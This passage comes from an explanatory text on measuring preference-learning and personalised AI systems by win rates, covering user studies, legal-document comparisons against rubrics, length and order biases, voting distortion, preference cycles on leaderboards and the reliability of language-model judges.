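| Own, food | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Own, images | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |
| Persona, food | 44.2% | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Persona, images | 46.9% | 81.5% | 90.0% |

Learning a person's preferences clearly helped. The random responses came from the same pool as the selected ones, so the pool can't explain the difference of about 40 percentage points. The evidence that UserAlign beats IIDBest is weaker. Among people who followed their own taste, UserAlign led by 9.1 points for food and 3.2 for images, but with 120 participants per method in each row, the standard error of each difference is about 5 points.

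Familiarity may account for part of that lead. UserAlign includes its current top-ranked response in every question, so many participants had probably already seen and chosen its final response. IIDBest asks random questions, so participants would have seen its final response less often. The study also tested each person on the same request they had answered questions about, in a session of about seven and a half minutes. A high win rate therefore doesn't show that the weights would suit the person's next request.

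### What a win rate doesn't need

None of these studies needed anyone's true weights to calculate a win rate. For UserAlign, nobody could have written them down, because the 64 or 512 features have no everyday meaning. The win rate also avoids the problems of scale that affect other scores. It stays the same if someone rescales safety, lengthens the weight vector or adds a constant to every reward, as long as the system's outputs don't change. The taxi company could compare itself with the rival that scores routes by accident rate, minutes and bends, because passengers would be comparing the rides.

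A win rate also tests the whole system, including the features, the planner or generator, and the way it presents the result. Companies want this information before a launch, but testing everything together makes a poor result harder to diagnose. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) compared personalised responses with those of GPT-4o. Because the researchers couldn't fine-tune GPT-4o, they generated a large pool of responses with randomly chosen attributes and selected the one that best matched the user's learned weights. They note that for some users they may find no personalisation that beats the baseline. Even accurate weights can't produce a win if the pool contains nothing better than the baseline response. Including a random response from the pool, as Pădurean and colleagues did, helps to separate the value of the weights from the quality of the pool.

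People also make comparisons more reliably than ratings, as the psychologist L. L. Thurstone observed in 1927.

### Lawyers, comparisons and rubrics

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested comparison against rubric scoring on legal work. A rubric is a list of criteria that each earn or lose points, and it is the usual alternative to comparison in such fields. Testing which method works better requires knowing which document is better, and using either method to decide that would be circular. Yang and colleagues therefore built known quality differences into the documents, much as a simulation sets the true weights w* in advance.

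The study used 30 tasks written by former lawyers at large firms, such as drafting a closing checklist for a share purchase. For each task, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. Its instructions for each document set six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness, to that document's level. There were 50 versions of each document, so two lawyers seldom saw the same one.

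The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. On each task, a lawyer judged three documents, one from each level, either by scoring them with a rubric written by legal experts or by comparing them in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the higher-quality document won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
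| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

For rubrics, the document with the higher score counts as the winner, and a tie counts as half a win. The 12.7-point difference in the first row has a 95% interval of 6.7 to 18.6 points. Comparisons also did better than rubrics with all eight language models tested in place of the lawyers.

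The contrast between 66.9% and 0.908 shows that modestly accurate individual judgments can combine into an accurate ranking. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If 17 independent judges are each right 67% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. In the study, the pooled comparisons put 82 of the 90 pairs (91%) in the intended order. Pooling helped the rubrics much less. About three quarters of comparisons on a single criterion were ties, and adding raters doesn't help if the criteria don't cover what separates two documents.

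The comparisons also show that repeated judgments from the same lawyer add less information than independent ones. Treating all 1,530 as independent would give an interval of about 2.4 points either side of 66.9%. Yang and colleagues resampled whole lawyers instead, and their interval is nearly twice as wide, from 62.2% to 71.5%. That width is what about 390 independent comparisons would give.

Length complicates the result, because the better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. A judge who ignored the law and picked the longer document would have scored almost perfectly. To test how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 of their comparisons with the lengths reversed. The excellent document stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker one to be longer by about as much as it had been shorter. The excellent document's win rate fell from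 70.3% to 43.7%.

A simple model splits the original advantage over 50% into a part due to length, L, and a remainder, Q, and assumes that the rewriting only reverses the sign of L:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

This gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0, so about 66% of the advantage is associated with length. If the documents were equally long, the excellent one would win 57% of the time. This estimate is rough. The 95% interval for the share that remains after removing length runs from 6% to 57%, and it doesn't account for similarities between judgments on the same task.

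Yang and colleagues warn against calling the whole length effect bias. A longer legal document may cover more exceptions and reason more carefully, which the lawyers should reward. The rewriting may also have changed the quality of the weaker documents, which would violate the model's assumption. The follow-up used only comparisons, so it can't show how much of the comparisons' lead over rubrics would remain if the documents were equally long.

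## Where a human win rate misleads

A win rate counts every vote equally, however much the voter cares about the result. Suppose the taxi company changes its route planner, so that 60 passengers each gain 0.1 points of reward and 40 each lose 0.5. If each passenger votes for the planner that gives her more reward, the new one wins 60% of comparisons. But the average reward changes by 0.6×0.1 − 0.4×0.5 = −0.14, so the passengers are worse off overall.

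People's mistakes can reduce this problem, because people make fewer of them when more is at stake. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 10, the 60 passengers with small gains vote for the new planner 73% of the time, and the 40 with large losses almost never do. The win rate is then 44%, which correctly favours the old planner. A higher β makes choices more consistent, so votes depend less on the size of each passenger's gain or loss, and the win rate passes 50% once β exceeds about 16.

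Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how large the loss can be. They give each user her own utilities, between 0 and 1, and assume Bradley–Terry choices. A method's distortion is the highest average utility available divided by the average utility of what the method picks, in the worst case. For two options, according to *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026), picking the one with more votes has a distortion of at most

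$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This is 1.08 at β = 1 and 5.0 at β = 10. The taxi company scores routes from 0 to 10, so β = 1 on its scale corresponds to β = 10 here.

An example modelled on one by Gölz and colleagues, with β set to 10, comes close to the limit. For 4.8% of users, the first system has a utility of 1 and the second 0. For everyone else, the first has a utility of 0 and the second 0.01. The small group almost always votes for the first system, and the rest do so 47.5% of the time, so its overall win rate is 50%. But its average utility is 0.048, five times the second's. The limit is a worst case, and the proof doesn't show how close real systems come to it.

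Asking people how much better one output is than another can recover some of the lost information. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) defines a "price of ignoring intensities", which is how much worse the best worst-case guarantee becomes when a voting rule isn't given the strength of people's preferences. But people use rating scales differently, so two people with equally strong preferences may choose different ratings, such as "much better" and "slightly better".

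### Users who vanish in the average

A win rate of 60% can mean that every passenger prefers the system on 60% of trips. It can also mean that 60 of every 100 passengers always prefer it and the other 40 never do, in which case the company could please everyone by running both systems. Distinguishing these cases requires more than one answer per person. If each passenger compared the systems on ten trips, nearly everyone in the first case would pick this one between three and nine times, while everyone in the second would pick it ten times or not at all.

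The average also depends on which group gives the most answers. If a system wins 60% of comparisons among 90 majority passengers and 20% among 10 minority passengers, its pooled win rate, called the micro average, is 56%. The macro average, which weights the two groups equally, is 40%.

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, found a similar gap on PRISM and Community Alignment when they grouped people by education. They measured preference margins, or how much more probable a language model makes a person's preferred response than the rejected one. Small education groups tended to have margins below both averages, but they contributed too few comparisons to affect the micro average much.

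Training can both hide and create such gaps. With a single β for everyone, weak preferences that occur often can outweigh strong ones that occur rarely. Imai and colleagues instead learn a distribution of β, and report higher macro-averaged margins on PRISM with a similar micro average. These margins measure how well the model fits people's recorded choices, not whether the smaller groups would prefer its new responses.

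Some studies take a majority vote on each pair before they calculate the win rate. This discards the minority votes, so the win rate usually looks more decisive than one calculated from single votes. If 70% of people prefer a system's output on every pair, a majority of three judges prefers it 78% of the time. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses majority votes to compare 15 language models in social situations, with at least three annotators per pair, and discards pairs on which all three disagree.

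Reporting win rates by user or by group addresses most of this. In the 4.8% example, the win rate would be 100% for the small group and 47.5% for the rest. The confidence intervals for small groups will be wide, since ten people with one comparison each give a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

Splitting the results by task helps too. Wang and colleagues found that rankings of models were consistent within scenarios such as friendship, romance and family, but correlated only weakly between them. A company building a companionship app could therefore choose the wrong model if it relied on the overall ranking.

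### Good output from wrong weights

A system can win because its output is good in ways unrelated to the learned weights. Suppose the company's clean new cars add 1.5 points to the passenger's reward on any route. The baseline takes the motorway, and β is 1. The table shows the company's win rate when it learns her weights correctly and takes the back road, and when it learns them wrongly and takes the motorway.

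| Company's weights | Baseline uses an old car | Baseline uses the same new car |
|---|---|---|
| Right (back road) | 88% | 62% |
| Wrong (motorway) | 82% | 50% |

Against the old car, even the wrong weights score 82%. Giving both sides the same car removes its contribution.

A stronger optimiser can have the same effect as a better car. Under the earlier Gaussian assumption, the option that the learned weights rank highest among n random ones has an expected gain of cos θ times the expected maximum of n standard normal variables, where θ is the angle between the learned and true weights. With the passenger's exact weights and five candidate routes, the expected gain over a random route is 1.16 standard deviations. The vector (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), which swaps her highest and lowest priorities, has a cosine of 0.763 with her true weights. With ten candidates it gains 0.763 × 1.54 = 1.17, so a researcher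 who compared the two systems would see roughly a tie.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) provided an early sign that win rates depend on more than fit to preferences. It measures ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a language model gives a higher probability to the response people preferred than to the one they rejected. Most of the tuned models it tested scored below 60% on common datasets.

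Chen and colleagues also trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to people's choices without a separate reward model. At first, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, the win rate fell while accuracy and the loss on held-out choices kept improving. The researchers speculate that fitting the choices too closely had damaged the model's general ability to write. They used a single dataset for this training, and GPT-4 rather than people judged the 500 responses behind each win rate.

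A researcher can isolate the effect of the weights by keeping the generator, prompt and number of candidates fixed. She could produce one output with the passenger's learned weights and another with a different user's, then ask the passenger to choose. Hwang and colleagues' household-robot study came close to this design, since both trajectories in each comparison came from the same method.

A win rate near 50% under this control could mean that the learned weights are wrong, that the two users want the same thing, or that the generator ignores its weights. To help separate these explanations, researchers can choose pairs of users with clearly different weights and report how often their outputs differ. A second control, with all weights equal, shows whether the learned weights do better than a guess.

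### Baselines and cycles

A win rate is always measured against a reference. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves that any measure based only on preference data must be a form of win rate against some reference set of responses if it is consistent with both people's choices and how often a model produces each response. The proof doesn't determine which reference to use, and when preferences form a cycle, the choice of reference can reverse a ranking.

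In a hypothetical example, three taxi companies, Red, Green and Blue, have routes that score (9, 6, 3), (6, 3, 9) and (3, 9, 6) for safety, speed and comfort. Three passengers judge them, each giving a weight of 0.6 to her favourite objective and 0.2 to each of the others.

| Passenger's favourite objective | Red | Green | Blue | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 7.2 | 6.0 | 4.8 | Red, Green, Blue |
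| Speed | 6.0 | 4.8 | 7.2 | Blue, Red, Green |
| Comfort | 4.8 | 7.2 | 6.0 | Green, Blue, Red |

Each passenger's preferences are consistent, but two of the three prefer Red to Green, two prefer Green to Blue, and two prefer Blue to Red. Red scores 67% and Blue 33% when Green is the baseline, but Blue scores 67% and Green 33% when Red is. If a company replaced Green with Red, Red with Blue and then Blue with Green, each replacement would win 67% of comparisons with its predecessor, and the company would end up where it started. Red, Green and Blue all have an average reward of 6.0. Bradley–Terry noise with β = 1 reduces each 67% to 54% but doesn't remove the cycle.

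Social choice theorists have long known that a group's preferences can be cyclic even when each member's are consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a single language model's choices could look inconsistent for the same reason, if several competing orderings shape them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) hypothesises that people broadly agree on how to rank general quality, such as truthfulness and safety, while their preferences about style and brevity can be cyclic.

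On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for one. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) analysed votes from an early release of the site's data. GPT-4 clearly ranked first, winning more than half its comparisons against every other selected model, but the votes didn't give a consistent order for all the models below it.

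Sampling error can also create cycles. If three systems are equally good and a separate sample of votes decides each pair, the results will form a cycle one time in four. In *Social Arena*, each pair of models met 50 to 80 times, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 6 to 7 points. Before treating a cycle as real, a researcher should check that the winner's rate in each of the three pairs is clearly above 50%.

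A public leaderboard hides cycles because it usually reduces all the votes to one score per model. Chatbot Arena fits a single Bradley–Terry model, and Gölz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the average utility of its top-ranked model could be only about 1/β of another model's when β is large. The ranking also depends on which models are compared most often. If Red were compared with Green ten times as often as either was compared with Blue, the fit would put Red first, although two thirds of voters prefer Blue to Red. Gölz and colleagues are particularly concerned about this because Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

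Publishing the whole table of head-to-head results lets readers see any cycles and lets a company compare two systems directly. For choosing among many systems, Gölz and colleagues favour a rule called maximal lotteries. The rule chooses a system at random, with probabilities set so that no other mixture of systems beats this one on average. Here, that means using Red, Green and Blue a third of the time each. The rule's distortion never exceeds the limit for two options, however many systems there are.

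### Length, order and correctness

Judges often prefer longer answers. In common preference datasets, Chen and colleagues note, the response people chose is usually the longer one, and in *JudgmentBench* reversing the lengths of legal documents cut the better document's win rate from 70% to 44%. A researcher can estimate what would happen at equal length by adding a length term to the Bradley–Terry model:

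$$P(\text{system wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(q+\lambda d))}$$

Here d is 1 when the system's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter, λ is the effect of length, and q is the system's remaining advantage. Suppose the system writes the longer answer in 80% of comparisons, and wins 70% of those and 40% of the rest. Its raw win rate is 64%. Solving for q and λ gives q = 0.22 and λ = 0.63, so the system would win 55.5% of comparisons if the answers were equally long. More than half of its lead over 50% came from writing the longer answer more often.

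Researchers can control for other style features, such as lists and headings, by adding terms for them. But as with the legal documents, a longer answer may be better, in which case the adjustment removes part of what people wanted. Reporting the win rate with and without the adjustment, as Imai and colleagues do for length with a model judge, shows readers how much the adjustment changes the result.

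If a judge tends to pick the first answer, randomising the order stops this bias from favouring either side, but it still pulls the win rate towards 50%. For example, if the judge picks the first answer regardless of content in a fifth of comparisons, and otherwise prefers the system 70% of the time, the win rate with randomised order is 66%.

*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) uses a stricter method, in which the judge compares each pair in both orders and inconsistent results are discarded. Discarding them can exaggerate a lead. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, the judge consistently prefers the system on 30 and the baseline on 10, and picks whichever answer comes first on the other 60. Discarding those 60 gives a win rate of 75%, while counting them as ties, worth half a win each, gives 60%. Reports should therefore give the number of discarded pairs next to the win rate.

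Correctness is a harder problem because people often don't know the answers to the questions they ask. For *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) collected 1.3 million human choices between long answers from Chatbot Arena, Reddit, Stack Exchange and an earlier research dataset. On a sample of about 5,000, they fitted a logistic regression to nine features of the answers. Coherence had a weight of 0.59, completeness 0.41 and factuality only 0.05.

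The small weight on factuality is weak evidence that people overlook false claims. An automated tool scored factuality, and errors in its scores would push the weight towards zero. The weight would also be small if both answers in most pairs were about equally accurate. Still, the result gives no reason to treat a high win rate as evidence of accuracy. Using expert judges and giving them more time and access to sources would help, as would testing correctness separately.

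### When judges disagree

Even trained judges can disagree a lot. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had three raters score each of 5,364 responses on six qualities. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, averaged 0.28 and was 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but α was still low because most scores were high, so raters would often match by chance.

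Agreement between judges also helps to interpret a win rate. If opinion on every pair splits 60 to 40 in the system's favor, two random judges agree on 52% of pairs. If all judges prefer the system on the same 60% of prompts and the baseline on the other 40%, they always agree. The win rate is 60% in both cases, but in the second the company can find the prompts on which its system loses and improve it there. Measuring agreement requires more than one judge for at least some pairs.

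### Replacing people with a model

Human judgments cost far more than a language model's. Wang and colleagues spent $132,400 recruiting and training annotators and collected 17,676 votes, or about $7.50 per vote, though the annotators also wrote critiques and judged nine separate aspects of each response. At the price Jahan and colleagues list for GPT-4o, reading a question and two answers, about 750 words in total, costs roughly half a cent.

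Three studies from 2026 measured how closely model judges match people.

| Study | Judge's task | Model judges | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jahan and colleagues | Pick the better of two long answers | 68–69% agreement | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Pick a response, or call both good or both poor | 43–45% agreement | 84% agreement |
| Tiwari | Score an answer from 0 to 100 | Correlations of 0.28 and 0.34 | Average correlation of 0.97 |

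The first two rows use different tasks, and guessing would score 50% on the first and 25% on the second. Jahan and colleagues' logistic regression used only nine features and scored 68%, about the same as the language models. Wang and colleagues tested newer judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 152 items. The standard error is about 4 points, which is too large to rank the four models, but the gap of about 40 points between them and people is too large to be chance.

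*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested whether two small models repeated their own scores. One gave the same score three times in a row to 97% of answers and the other to 92%, but both models' scores correlated weakly with the human averages. The study used 300 answers from GPT-2, an old and very small language model, so its results may not apply to stronger judges. But it shows that repeating a model's judgments can't establish that they match people's.

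Model judges have biases of their own. In Jahan and colleagues' test, GPT-4o chose the longer answer in 59% of the cases where it disagreed with people. Swapping the order of the answers changed the three judges' accuracy by two points or less, but many individual verdicts could have flipped and cancelled out in the average. The judges also made circular choices, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Random choices would form a cycle at least a quarter of the time.

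Some judges favour their own writing. To measure this, Spiliopoulou and colleagues predict a judge's score from the human score and add a term for the judge's own responses. In their example, the judge's score is 0.8 times the human score, plus 0.25 if the response is its own. If people score two responses at 0.5, the judge gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40. Without the human scores, a researcher couldn't tell whether the judge's own responses were better or the judge was biased. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses and those of related models, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down.

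Generating both outputs with the same model and changing only the weights largely removes this bias, because any bias toward that model then affects both outputs. Personalised systems still have a more basic problem. The judge has no information about what the passenger wants, so it can assess only general quality. If the researcher gives it the learned weights ŵ, it will score the system higher for following ŵ, even when ŵ is wrong.

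A small human sample can correct a model judge's estimate of a system's win rate. Suppose the judge's estimate is 64% on 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs that people also judge, the win rate is 65% according to the model and 58% according to people. The model's figure is 7 points higher, so the corrected estimate is 64 − 7 = 57%.

Whether the correction reduces the number of human judgments needed depends on how often the model and people agree on individual pairs. With 90% agreement, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points, about what 1,100 human judgments alone would give. With 70% agreement, roughly the level in Jahan and colleagues' test, the standard error is 2.5 points, which is worse than the 2.2 points from the 500 human judgments alone. Giving the model's judgments less weight avoids that loss of precision, but all 10,000 of them then improve the estimate only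 as much as about 80 more human judgments would.
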